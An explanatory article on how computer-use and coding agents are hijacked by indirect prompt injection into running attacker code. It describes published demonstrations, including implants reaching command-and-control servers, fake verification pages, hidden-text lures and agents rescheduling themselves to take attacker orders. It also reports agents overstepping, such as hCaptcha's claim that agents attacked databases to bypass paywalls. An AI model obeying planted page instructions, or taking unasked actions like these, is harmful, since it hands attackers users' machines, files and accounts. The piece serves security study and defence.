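# Hijacking desktop computer-use agents into downloading and running attacker code

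## What a computer-use agent is and how it can be hijacked

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer by reading screenshots and issuing clicks, keystrokes and, in some products, shell commands (text instructions to the operating system). The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works through the same windows and menus a person would use. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, both offer such agents, and since spring 2026 both have offered versions that work on the user's own machine.

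In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a web page, message or file that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. The same attack on a chatbot produces wrong text, but an agent with a mouse and a command line can also download and run a program.

Suppose a user makes a harmless request, asking the agent to install a program by following a forum post. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on everyday tasks of this kind. Now suppose a stranger has replied in the thread with the genuine installation steps plus one more, which downloads the stranger's own program.

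### The loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for Claude, describes a cycle between the model and software that a developer writes. The software sends the model the user's task and a list of available tools. The model replies with actions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking at specific pixel coordinates or typing text. The model has no connection to the computer itself, so the software carries out each action and returns the result, often a new screenshot. The model then uses that result to choose its next action. The cycle ends when the model requests no more actions or the software reaches a preset limit on rounds.

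For the forum task, the agent might take a screenshot of the desktop, open the browser, take a screenshot of the thread, and then issue an installation command. The user doesn't need to do anything between these steps. A single reply from the model can contain several actions and complete a multistep operation, so Anthropic advises developers who want a human check to put it before each action.

Content that the agent saw earlier, such as a forum reply it read several steps ago, can also shape what it does next. OpenAI explains in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), its announcement of the model behind its Operator product, that the model reasons over current and past screenshots and actions.

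### Whose instruction is it?

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the agent as a policy *π*(*aₜ* | *hₜ*, *oₜ*, *g*, *c*). At step *t* the agent picks an action *aₜ* given its internal state *hₜ*, its latest observation *oₜ*, the user's goal *g* and a set of constraints *c*. The formula lists the goal and the observation as separate inputs, but they are much less separate inside a language model, because the user's request, the web page and whatever a stranger typed on that page all arrive in one sequence of tokens, the small units in which a model processes input.

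Developers label the parts of that sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes the usual scheme, in which role tags mark where each stretch of text came from, such as the user or a tool. A web page arrives under the tool tag, so the model should treat it as information and not as instructions. This can fail if the model doesn't recognise the role or recognises it but doesn't respect it. The paper's experiments suggest that the problem is recognition. Models misjudge which role a passage belongs to, partly because of how the passage is written, and the degree of confusion predicts whether an injection succeeds.

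Older technologies also let data be mistaken for commands, but engineers fixed the problem. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that the telephone network once carried voices and control signals on the same channel, so a caller could whistle commands to it. Moving the signals to a separate channel fixed this. In databases, parameterised queries guarantee that the engine never treats a user's entry as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token, and concludes that a complete fix may never come. The Record reported that the agency prefers to class the problem as a "confused deputy", in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its authority.

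That argument is about guarantees, and in practice injections often fail. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports results for 31 injection scenarios. The model was susceptible in 62% of them with no mitigations, 47% with protective prompting alone, and 23% in its final form. OpenAI had collected scenarios that worked on earlier versions of the model, so the figures do not estimate a rate for the open web, and they are now dated. Anthropic trains Claude to resist injections and runs classifiers (small detection models) over what the tools return, including screenshots. When a classifier flags something, it steers Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user. Anthropic still warns, in documentation recent enough to cover Claude Opus 5.5, that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands found in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

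Even perfect role tags would not fully resolve the forum example, because the user has told the agent to do what the post says. An agent that ignored every instruction on the page would fail at the task, so it has to tell a proper installation step from a malicious one. That requires judgement about software as well as about who is speaking. Liao and colleagues suspect, for much the same reason, that agents are more susceptible when a task involves turning web advice into local actions.

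### What the attacker controls

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. In the usual threat model for these attacks, the attacker controls some content that the agent will read but cannot change the user's request, the developer's instructions to the model, or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

Studies differ on how much of the content an agent sees is assumed to be under the attacker's control. Liao and colleagues assume the attacker can only add text where a site lets people write, such as in forum comments, chat messages and shared files. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, by Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), also includes the page's code and layout, linked files and the output of external tools. Liao and colleagues consider full control of a page unrealistic. That seems right for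 an established forum with working access controls, but it is less convincing for a site the attacker owns, which an agent can reach by following links.

The attacker does not know what the user asked the agent to do and has to guess. This is easy in a thread about installing a program, since most readers are there to install it. Liao and colleagues study cases in which the guess is correct, so their results describe agents that encounter an injection matched to the user's task, rather than agents browsing in general.

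Hijacking is a different problem from a user asking for something harmful. OpenAI distinguishes between cases where the user, the model or the website is misaligned. Operator refused 97% of harmful agentic tasks in one internal evaluation, while the same model was susceptible in 23% of the injection scenarios. The two test sets are not comparable case by case, but refusing harmful requests does not show that a model can resist injection. In the forum example, the user is the victim, and the agent has no reason to refuse the request.

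### Where the attacker's code would run

When Operator launched in January 2025, it ran in a browser that OpenAI hosted. Developers who build on Claude often give it a disposable container, and the newest products work on the user's own desktop. The same malicious forum post has different consequences in each environment because the blast radius, which is everything a hijacked agent can read, change or contact from where it runs, is different.

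A container is an isolated software environment that a developer can delete and rebuild. Anthropic's reference setup runs a small Linux desktop in a container, with a virtual display, Firefox, an office suite and a file manager. Attacker code can run there because the container has working programs, files and usually a network connection. Anthropic advises developers to use a container with minimal privileges or a dedicated virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software and more strongly isolated from its host. It also advises them to keep login details away from the model. These measures limit the damage, but attacker code can still run inside either environment.

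The hosted browser looks safer still. The developer Simon Willison wrote at the time that OpenAI ran a copy of Chrome in the cloud for each Operator user. A file that Operator downloaded would be saved on OpenAI's servers, not on the user's disk. Accordingly, *ChatGPT Operator*, a security researcher's post on the blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated theft of the user's data. Willison also noted that a prompt injection had already hijacked Claude's computer use in 2024.

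A browser runs on a local system that can also be attacked, and in Operator's case that system belonged to the vendor, OpenAI. Jones and colleagues planted a forum post that led Operator through a series of individually plausible steps, which ended with their code running inside the container under the browser. They needed no elevated privileges and no memory-corruption bug. They reported the attack to OpenAI, which has since tightened the sandbox and blocked access to the sensitive file locations.

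An agent running on the user's own desktop lacks that buffer. Anthropic announced this mode in March 2026 and extended it to Windows on April 3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). OpenAI followed on April 16 with an update to its coding agent, announced in *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026). Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* warns that computer use runs on "your actual desktop", with access to the apps the user approves. If the forum's extra program started there with the user's ordinary permissions, it could access whatever those permissions cover, including documents and browser data on most personal machines.

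Both vendors restrict what the agent can do through the screen. Anthropic has the user approve each app for the session and attaches a warning to terminals and code editors, which it considers equivalent to shell access. Claude can click but not type in those apps, and it can only view browsers. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, Codex cannot automate terminal apps, authenticate as an administrator or approve the Mac's security and privacy prompts. Both products can also run shell commands through a separate tool with its own sandbox and approval settings, so whether the forum's command would run also depends on those settings.

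Some products fit more than one category. Anthropic's *Getting started with Cowork* describes an agent that runs code and shell commands in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers but reaches local files and the browser through an app on the user's computer. A malicious program might then start on a server, while the agent that started it can still open the user's files.

### From the forum post to the attacker's server

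Attackers who get code onto a machine usually want to keep using it, so they install an implant, a program that connects the machine to their command-and-control server. The server sends commands to the machine and receives the output. The implant normally starts the connection, because home and office networks tend to block incoming connections and allow most outgoing ones. Once the implant is connected, the attacker can send commands to the machine directly, whatever the agent does next.

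In the forum example the attack has five stages, and different controls apply at each.

1. The agent meets the text. It opens the thread, and the planted reply appears in its screenshot. A blocklist of known bad sites can prevent this, and so can plain clumsiness: Liao and colleagues found in early trials that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, often failed to reach the page with the injection. They rightly do not count that as resistance.
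2. The agent accepts the extra step as part of its job. A refusal belongs here, as does a classifier that flags the screenshot. The chip maker NVIDIA gives a example of each outcome in NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*. Its researchers planted a bug report that asked the reader to download and run remote code. Anthropic's demonstration agent complied, while Cursor, a coding assistant, warned the user and declined.
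3. The agent obtains the code, through the browser or by a command. A network rule that allows only listed addresses can block the download, and the product can show a permission prompt, a request that the user approve an action first.
4. The code runs. Another permission prompt can come here, or an operating-system warning, the dialog by which Windows or macOS asks for confirmation before it runs untrusted software. Installing a package often executes code from the package, so this stage and the download can be a single command, with no separate launch for a control to catch.
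5. The implant contacts the command-and-control server. A rule on outgoing connections can cut it off. The code has still run by then, and it may already have deleted or altered files.

NVIDIA recommends that designers "assume prompt injection", meaning they treat the model's output as something an attacker may already control. Under that assumption, the model's refusals help but aren't enough to protect the system, so the design relies mainly on human approval, isolation and limits on outgoing traffic.

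User approval may also be unreliable, because in many products the model itself decides when to ask. OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks, and it asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it. That test concerned ordinary mistakes. In an attack, text that leads the model to treat a step as routine can also lead it to skip confirmation. Jones and colleagues therefore regard model-triggered confirmations as a probabilistic signal and want the surrounding software to enforce the hard limits.

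An operating system dialog appears regardless of the model's judgement, but an agent that controls the mouse may be able to dismiss it with a click. OpenAI prevents this in Codex by banning it from approving security prompts. Anthropic reserves the Escape key as the user's emergency stop, so an injected instruction cannot use it to dismiss a dialog.

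## Demonstrations in which a web page made an agent run attacker code

In October 2024, within days of Anthropic releasing its first computer-use agent, the security researcher Johann Rehberger carried out all five of those stages against it, from planted text to a connection with his own server. He describes the test in *ZombAIs*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Other researchers have since published similar attacks on other agents, and the attacks have become less direct as agents have got better at refusing obvious ones.

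### Claude Computer Use, October 2024

Rehberger set up a command-and-control server with Sliver, a toolkit that security testers use, and built an implant for Linux, the operating system Claude was using. He put the implant on a web server and wrote a page to go with it. Claude opened Firefox and pasted in the address to visit the page.

Instructions on the page got Claude to run a shell command on the first try, but getting the implant onto the machine took longer. In Rehberger's first couple of attempts, Claude was supposed to fetch the file with a shell command, and it refused, citing the untrusted address and the use of a download tool. He then wrote a simpler page that presented the file as a support tool to download in the browser and launch, and Claude clicked the link.

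At first Claude couldn't find the file in the downloads folder, so it searched with a shell command. It then changed the file's permissions to make it executable and ran it. Rehberger's server showed a new connection, and he opened a session on Claude's machine and found his implant there. He doesn't mention a person having to approve anything.

Claude objected to one way of fetching the file but not to the other. Once the implant had arrived through the browser, Claude used the shell to find it and start it. The page gave no instructions for handling missing files or permissions, but Claude solved those problems itself because it had accepted launching the program as its task. The author of an ordinary malicious script has to anticipate such problems, but a capable agent can work around them, so this part of the attack could become more reliable as agents improve.

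The test is two years old and used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. The result doesn't show how often a current Claude model would do the same.

### The demonstrations that followed

In the same month, Martin (2024) got Claude to delete its entire file system and described the attack in *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*, a post for the security company HiddenLayer. Rehberger repeated his earlier attack, this time on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and published it on Embrace The Red in August 2025 as *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*. NVIDIA presented its tests that month at Black Hat, a security conference. Most recently, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) attacked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, written for Mozilla's 0din security team.

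Several of these attacks ended in a remote shell, a connection through which the attacker types commands on the victim's machine.

| Test | Agent | Entry point | Result | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embrace The Red, 2024 | Claude Computer Use | Web page | Implant connected to the server | None described |
| Martin, 2024 | Claude Computer Use | PDF in the user's home folder | File system deleted | None described |
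| Embrace The Red, 2025 | OpenHands | Web page | Implant connected to the server | None described; Rehberger recommends adding it |
| NVIDIA, 2025 | Anthropic's demonstration agent | Bug report on GitHub | Remote shell | None described |
| NVIDIA, 2025 | Cursor | Proposed code change on GitHub | Remote shell | None, with auto-run on |
| Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026 | Claude Code | Setup notes in a code repository | Remote shell | No "suspicious command"; permission setting not stated |

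Martin's attack used a PDF instead of a web page. The user asked Claude to open a PDF of setup instructions and carry them out, and the instructions included a destructive command. Claude recognised the danger and stopped, but it ran the command after Martin reworked the document to make the danger harder to recognise. According to Martin, Claude has to both notice that an instruction is dangerous and conclude that it should not follow it, so an attacker can target either judgement. He ran the test in Anthropic's Linux container, and the system he destroyed was disposable.

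Rehberger's OpenHands test is better evidence than Martin's that an agent will follow instructions on a web page, because Rehberger asked OpenHands only to open a website, while Martin's user had asked Claude to follow the document. Rehberger reused the page text from the 2024 test with a different program, and the attack worked. The developer, All Hands AI, tells people who run OpenHands locally to keep it in a sandbox. Rehberger agrees that this limits the damage, but points out that any code, data or passwords inside the sandbox are still exposed.

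Anthropic's demonstration agent followed the explicit instruction in NVIDIA's bug report to download and run remote code, but Cursor refused. The researchers then submitted a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) that made the project depend on a new package. When a user asked Cursor to review open pull requests, it installed the package to test the change, and the package ran the attackers' code during installation.

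NVIDIA attributes Cursor's initial refusal to guardrails, which may well be right. But Anthropic's agent read the bug report from a screenshot, while Cursor received the text directly. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the guardrails from that of the input or other differences between the products.

Hall and Engelbrecht went further and removed nearly everything that looks like an attacker's instruction. Their repository held ordinary setup notes and a package that would not work until it was initialised. The user asked Claude Code to get the project running. Claude Code installed the package, hit an error, and ran the missing setup step identified in the error message. The setup script fetched a value from outside the repository and executed it, which opened a remote shell under the developer's own account. The malicious code was never in the repository, so a scan of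 its files would not have found it.

A developer who followed the same notes by hand would have opened the same shell. Claude Code only removed the pause in which a careful developer might have read the script. Hall and Engelbrecht write that there was "no suspicious command anyone had to approve", which leaves open whether the user approved an innocent-looking one. They want agents to show what a setup command will run, including anything its scripts fetch.

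### What newer models changed

By 2026 blunt instructions were less reliable, at least against Claude Code. *Exploit Brief*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes a case from that spring. The maintainer of jqwik, a software-testing library, planted text telling coding agents to delete the jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not.

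The institute's own attack avoided overt commands, because its researchers expected current models to flag them. The researchers asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to test the security of a copy of a genuine open-source library. They had added a malicious program to the copy and arranged the surrounding files so that running the program looked like part of the test. Both agents ran it without asking the user. The attack worked on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Although the researchers had designed it for Claude Code, it also worked unchanged on Codex with GPT-5.5.

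Claude Code was running in auto mode, in which an action needs the user's approval unless a classifier rates it as safe. The researchers ran Codex in a similar mode. In August 2026 Rehberger also got Claude Code to run his code in auto mode, this time with Opus 5. Willison (2026) reports that in a few runs Claude detected the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the clean-up command.

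Willison reports that Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three successes in five runs for the main attack, and three in five and four in five for two versions of a second attack. For three successes in five runs, the standard exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 15% to 95%. Rehberger cautions that these are small samples and not a general rate.

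Crosley contrasts them with a third-party evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, in which no injection succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode across 72 scenarios, each run ten times. Both results can be right, because the evaluators measured performance on a prepared set of scenarios, while Rehberger was looking for any attack that worked. The evaluation's 720 runs were also not 720 different attacks, since each scenario was repeated ten times.

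It is also unclear whether Rehberger's 2026 attack counts as prompt injection. After a reader objected, Willison agreed that it doesn't fit the classic description, since Claude never mistakes a website's instructions for the user's. The harm comes from files that the attacker placed in the agent's working environment. The 0din test is arguably similar, since running the setup step was a reasonable way to do what the user had asked.

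The distinction affects which defences can help, because training a model to ignore commands in web content will not stop an attack that contains none.

### Operator leaked data without running code

Rehberger's attack on OpenAI's Operator, published in February 2025, took a user's private data without running attacker code on the user's machine. He explains on Embrace The Red that he placed the injected instruction in a GitHub issue, a public report that strangers can file on most projects. Operator read the issue and went to the settings page of the user's account on Hacker News, a discussion site where the user was logged in. It copied the private email address and typed it into a page Rehberger controlled. In similar tests, it gave away a home address and phone number from Booking.com.

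Operator sometimes asked the user to watch what it was doing and, as Willison explains, tended to ask for confirmation before submitting a form. But Rehberger's page transmitted text as Operator typed it, so there was no submission to confirm. When Rehberger instead tried to make Operator press an "Update" button on a site, the confirmation request generally stopped the attack.

The browser ran on OpenAI's servers, but the attack still reached the user's logged-in accounts, which may matter more to them than a disposable container like the one Martin wiped.

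Rehberger sent OpenAI the details about three weeks before he published. The demonstrations worked quite reliably until about a week before publication, when the specific attack stopped working. Rehberger (2026) later wrote in *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs* that OpenAI fixed the weakness within weeks, though he does not know how.

### When the agent itself takes the orders

In the 2024 attack, the implant that took commands from Rehberger's server was a program separate from Claude. In Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*, from March 2026, Rehberger had the hijacked agent take the commands itself, without a separate program.

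The attack starts with an ordinary injection. Rehberger used an email against OpenClaw, an agent that can act on incoming messages without the user being present. For two similar agents, Kimi Claw and NanoClaw, he used a document and a website. The injected instruction makes the agent set up a recurring job for itself. OpenClaw works through a file of standing instructions every 30 minutes by default, so an extra entry in that file is enough to make it keep contacting Rehberger's server. NanoClaw has no such file, so the injection creates a scheduled task instead.

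The server then sends the agent tasks in ordinary language. Rehberger asked one OpenClaw agent to open an Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it to his server. With a conventional implant, he would have had to send specific commands or supply a program, but the agent already had the necessary tools and could plan the steps.

This differs from a single successful injection because the contact is repeated. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* applies the term "promptware" to injections that work in stages, as malware does. In that account, an injection that disappears after one interaction is a nuisance, but if the attacker's text gets into the agent's long-term memory or into data it keeps rereading, the compromise lasts and the attacker can use it to build a command-and-control channel.

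The attack downloads no file and launches no new program, so it would not trigger an operating-system warning about untrusted software. Limits on outgoing connections could still cut the agent off from the server. Rehberger also recommends monitoring the agent's configuration files for changes. The recurring instruction is stored in those files, so deleting suspicious programs would not remove it.

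An agent is a less dependable implant than a program, however. Rehberger found that compromised agents sometimes followed only part of the attacker's instructions. One eventually began to ignore them, and another discovered the planted entry while summarising its daily notes. He therefore expects attackers to have less control over the outcome, but a partly followed instruction can still do damage.

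The attacks' success also depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at catching them, although Rehberger writes that some testing still revealed reliable ways past it. NanoClaw did not specify a model by default, so its software fell back on a very old one, which he thinks was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this made the attack easy. People using a new agent product in 2026 could therefore have been relying on a 2024 model without knowing it.

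### How much a demonstration can prove

One successful run proves that an attack can work against a particular agent in a particular setup. This is valuable, especially if people would otherwise assume that the model will refuse. But it doesn't establish a success rate, which requires a count of all attempts, including failures.

Most of these researchers give no such count. Rehberger mentions a couple of failed attempts in the 2024 Claude test, and Martin reports one refusal before his success. Hall and Engelbrecht don't report how many runs they did or which model Claude Code was using. Researchers also tend to revise an attack until it works and then publish the working version, so published demonstrations are almost all successes, however many attempts failed.

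Failed attempts often go unpublished, but Rehberger is more open about his than most researchers. In the Operator tests, he once got the agent to change his GitHub status without confirmation, but could not reproduce the result. In his talk slides, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), he notes that the coding agent Devin often refused the simpler form of an attack, but also claims that injections "often just work across agents". The OpenHands test and AI Now Institute's result with Codex support that claim, but neither shows how many other agents would have resisted.

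Commercial interests may also affect which results get published. HiddenLayer recommends its own detection product at the end of Martin's post, and NVIDIA recommends its own security tools. Companies selling a defence have more reason to publish a successful attack than a case where the agent refused, though that is no reason to think the results are false.

In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used Reddit posts to lead Claude Computer Use to a deliberately suspicious website, which offered a file as a VPN client (software for a private internet connection). Claude downloaded and ran the file in all ten trials. This is strong evidence that the result was not a fluke, although the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to about 69%.

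Even that figure applies only after the agent has reached the attacker's post. Li and colleagues did not plant posts on busy pages, to avoid disrupting real communities, and they have no estimate of how often an agent would encounter one in normal use. Rehberger's OpenHands test does not provide an estimate either, because he sent the agent to the malicious page himself.

Small changes in setup can reverse a result. In a separate test, Li and colleagues tried to make Claude enter stored credit card details on a fake shopping site. Claude did so in all ten trials when it reached the site through a Reddit post, and in none of ten when the researchers gave it the address directly. They conclude that Claude trusted the site because a familiar platform had linked to it. Yet in Rehberger's 2024 test, Claude went straight to an unknown page and ran its program. The tests had different goals and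 wording, so their results are compatible, but neither result could have been predicted from the other.

Press coverage can omit these limits. In *Mozilla Warns GitHub Repos Can Trick AI Tools Into Hacking Your PC*, Harper reported that the 0din team had found "widespread" malware across GitHub, but Hall and Engelbrecht had described only one demonstration repository and gave no count of infected projects or victims.

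## Fake verification pages aimed at agents

In most demonstrations so far, the attacker offered the agent a program or setup step that seemed to be part of its task. Criminals often trick people differently, by disguising a malicious command as a routine check that a visitor must pass to continue. In May 2025, Rehberger built a page that uses this trick on agents.

### ClickFix against people

ClickFix is a lure that gets the victim to run the attacker's command, often by posing as a verification or repair step. The victim usually arrives from a phishing email, a malicious advertisement or a legitimate website that attackers have hacked. The page displays a fake error or a fake CAPTCHA, a test websites use to tell people from programs. When the victim clicks a button, a script copies a command to the clipboard. The page then shows instructions for opening a system tool, such as the Run box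 in Windows or Terminal on a Mac, and pasting in the command, which downloads the malware when run.

The victim starts the command, and that is the point of the technique. Microsoft explained in August 2025 that this can get a campaign past security software that would stop an automatic download. On a Mac, as Microsoft added a year later, a command run in Terminal can also avoid some of the checks that macOS applies to downloaded apps. Obtaining the code and running it become a single action by the user, and the usual operating-system warning may never appear. (Apple has since added a separate warning for suspicious pastes into Terminal.)

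Microsoft first saw ClickFix in spring 2024, and by August 2025 it was seeing campaigns that targeted, but did not necessarily infect, thousands of devices every day. The most common payload was Lumma Stealer, a program that steals data, but some campaigns installed remote access tools, which serve as implants. Recorded Future's *ClickFix Campaigns Targeting Windows and macOS* (2026) reports that state-sponsored groups now use ClickFix, as do ordinary criminals. *How ClickFix Uses Fake CAPTCHAs to Compromise Users*, an article by the security vendor CybelAngel, cites a Microsoft report in which ClickFix accounted for 47% of the initial break-ins that one Microsoft team observed.

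In August 2026 Microsoft described a campaign against Mac users that ran on more than 250 domains. At first, the attackers sent the lure to anyone who opened one of their pages. The pages now run a script that collects details such as the visitor's screen size, time zone and graphics hardware, looks for signs of browser automation, and sends the results to the attackers' server. Visitors who seem to be on a genuine Mac get the lure, while bots, virtual machines and unexpected browsers get a blank page or a harmless decoy.

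The attackers presumably use the filter to hide from security researchers, but it would also affect which agents see the lure. An agent in a Linux container would probably get the decoy. An agent working in the user's browser on the user's Mac might well pass the filter, because the hardware and browser are real. Microsoft doesn't discuss agents here, so this is an inference from how the filter works.

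### Rehberger's test on Claude

Rehberger describes his version in Embrace the Red's *AI ClickFix* (2025). He had ChatGPT write most of the website, then asked Claude Computer Use, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to visit it. The attack closely followed the one used on people:

1. Claude saw what looked like a verification step and clicked the button.
2. A script on the page copied a command to the clipboard, and the page displayed further instructions with a picture of the terminal icon.
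3. Claude found the terminal on the desktop, opened it, pasted the command and ran it.
4. The command fetched a script from Rehberger's server and executed it.

The last instruction was to click a button that closed the check. A real attacker could then show the site the visitor expected. According to PromptRiskDB's *AI ClickFix*, which reproduces a catalogue record of the test, the script only opened the calculator. It could have installed an implant just as easily.

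Rehberger writes that the attack "repros well and refusals happened rarely". He doesn't report the number of runs or refusals needed to calculate an attack success rate. He also tried a few variations and says nearly all of them worked.

The ClickFix attack didn't depend on the clipboard, though the clipboard may have helped. In Rehberger's 2024 test, Claude had refused to fetch an implant with a shell command. The ClickFix command also downloaded something from an unknown address, but Claude didn't have to write it, or even read it, before pasting. Rehberger also tried putting the command on the page as ordinary text and having Claude type it into the terminal, and he reports that this worked "pretty well" too.

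### A safeguard that depends on appearance

Claude sometimes refused, and how often depended on how Rehberger worded the page. He guesses that Claude recognised an ordinary human-verification check, which it is trained to hand over to the user. Without counts, it is hard to say how large the effect was.

If he is right, the refusals were a weak form of protection. Anthropic would have trained Claude to hand a certain kind of check over to the user, for reasons that may have had little to do with malware, and that training happened to block an attack that looked similar. An attacker can change how the page looks, but the attack still depends on the agent taking a command from an unknown website and running it in a terminal. A safeguard tied to that action would be harder to avoid than one tied to the look of a CAPTCHA. It would also interfere with legitimate work, since developers often want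 an agent to run commands from a web page, as in the forum example.

Handing the check over to the user doesn't necessarily end the attack either. If the page is fake, the user is now looking at a normal ClickFix lure, which attackers designed for people, and may trust it more because the agent brought them there. *Scamlexity*, by the security company Guardio, describes a similar problem with Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Guardio's researchers sent a fake bank email with a link to a real phishing site. Comet opened the link, prompted the user to log in and helped to fill in the form, so the user never had to look at the sender's address or the link.

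So a handover is useful only if the agent also tells the user what the page's instructions are. No genuine check requires running a command in a terminal, and an agent that has read the instructions can point this out.

### PromptFix hides its instructions

Guardio also built PromptFix, its own descendant of ClickFix. In the test scenario, a scammer posing as a doctor's office sends the victim a link to some blood test results, and the victim asks Comet to deal with it. The link leads to a page where a person would see only what appears to be a simple checkbox. The page also contains text, hidden by styling, that gives the agent a reason to complete the check itself instead of leaving it to the user. Comet clicked the button, which downloaded a harmless file.

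Guardio calls this a drive-by download and correctly says that the file could have been malware, but it doesn't describe Comet opening the file. In AI ClickFix, the code ran. Guardio gives no success count for PromptFix, and it had a reason to publicise a success because it sells protection against online scams.

Guardio later told The Hacker News (*Experts Find AI Browsers Can Be Tricked*, 2025) that the attack also worked on ChatGPT's agent mode. In that case, the file landed in a virtual environment on the vendor's side, not on the user's computer.

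The two attacks differ mainly in where they put the instructions. Guardio's PromptFix addresses them to the model in text that people can't see, while Rehberger's AI ClickFix displays them on the page, where a user who happened to be watching could read them. Guardio observed Comet reading a page's underlying code, which is how invisible text would reach the model. An agent that works only from screenshots shouldn't receive that text, but Rehberger's instructions would appear in its screenshots. A filter that removes invisible text could stop PromptFix but not AI ClickFix, which doesn't use any.

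### Why the lure carries over

A trick designed for people won't necessarily work on a language model. Microsoft thinks attackers favour the Run box because most of their victims don't know what it is for. But Claude knew what a terminal was well enough to find one and use it, so unfamiliarity with the tools is a poor explanation for its behaviour.

According to Guardio, developers build agents to complete tasks quickly, and the lure exploits this. To an agent, a check that blocks its way looks like one more step towards what the user wanted. People have the same habit, and Microsoft describes it as a tendency to solve minor technical problems. Agents may be more vulnerable than people because clearing obstacles is a routine part of their work.

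Agents have to deal with cookie notices before they can use many websites. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) demonstrates how an attacker can exploit this by placing a fake cookie notice inside an advertising banner. The tested agent had a system-level defence against injection, but when its software used a vision model to locate the cookie notice, the model returned the position of the fake one, and the click led to a page the attackers controlled. The simplest version needs only an image and a link, which any advertiser can supply. The attack redirects the agent and doesn't run code, but malicious advertising is also one of the ways people arrive at ClickFix pages.

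hCaptcha, which sells human-verification checks, reports that agents in its tests attacked a site's database without being asked to and injected scripts to get around paywalls. The company has a commercial interest in showing that agents are hard to stop, and getting around a barrier is different from following instructions on it. Still, an agent that takes such steps to get past a barrier seems unlikely to stop at a check that comes with easy instructions.

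Some agents hand verification checks to the user, which should make fake ones less effective, but not all agents do this. *CaptchaArena* (2026) is a dataset for training computer-use agents on interactive CAPTCHAs. An agent trained to solve these might be more willing to start on a fake one, but it might also have seen enough real ones to notice that something was wrong. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger.

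The lure also requires an agent that can reach a browser, a terminal and, in the attack's usual form, a clipboard that both can use. Rehberger's setup had all three. An agent confined to a hosted browser has no terminal to open. On the user's own desktop, the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI place on browsers and terminals should prevent an agent working through the screen from completing the exact sequence from 2025. However, the agent could read a command on a page and enter it in its separate shell tool without using the clipboard. The version of AI ClickFix that displays the command in plain text may therefore matter more for these newer products.

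### How MITRE classifies it

MITRE is an American non-profit whose catalogues of attack techniques many security teams use as a common vocabulary. *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue for AI systems, has included a technique called "AI Agent Clickbait" since November 2025. The entry covers deceptive web content that baits computer-use agents or AI browsers into clicking buttons, copying code or visiting particular pages. According to the entry, this can end with the agent running malicious code on the user's operating system. Both AI ClickFix and PromptFix fit this definition.

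In the July 2026 release, MITRE rates the maturity of AI Agent Clickbait as "Demonstrated". It rates other techniques "Realized", including the use of language models to generate malicious commands, which the hacking group APT28 has done in a real campaign.

The catalogue entry provides a useful label but little independent evidence. PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Clickbait*, a mirror of the catalogue, lists only one case study, Rehberger's own test, and marks it as an exercise. The mirror places the technique under "Execution", the stage at which malicious code runs. It links no mitigations, but Embrace the Red recommends isolation, network limits and monitoring.

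PromptRiskDB's case record uses the label "Privilege Escalation", which means gaining higher permissions, for the step in which Claude pastes and runs the command. But nothing in Rehberger's account suggests that the command had more permissions than Claude already had. Those permissions were enough for the attack, because an ordinary user account can run a downloaded script.

### No retest and no known campaign

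There appears to be no published retest of AI ClickFix on a 2026 model, and so no measured success rate for one. The original page may well fail today, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old and newer Claude models are better at catching blunt injections. A revised page might still work, because a fake check makes the attacker's code look like part of the task, much as the AI Now Institute's attack did.

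There also appears to be no public report of criminals using a ClickFix-style page against agents, though they have tried other attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two real campaigns found by the security company Zscaler, a payment scam and a fake cryptocurrency service. Both used hidden text on pages that the attackers had pushed up the search rankings. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, has also found injections on live websites, including one meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

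Google searched a public archive of billions of web pages for known kinds of prompt injection and found some sites with commands that would delete the files of anyone using an AI assistant. Google's researchers thought the simple injection they showed was unlikely to succeed, according to a passage quoted in Shamelessly Plugged's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026). Most of the people who wrote the injections seemed to be running experiments or playing pranks.

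A search like this could easily miss a fake verification page, because the page's instructions can read like ordinary website text and a filter like the one on the Mac campaign would show a crawler nothing suspicious. Investigators could also miss a case on a victim's machine. Microsoft notes that Windows keeps a history of commands entered in the Run box, but the history would presumably look the same whether a person or an agent pasted the command.

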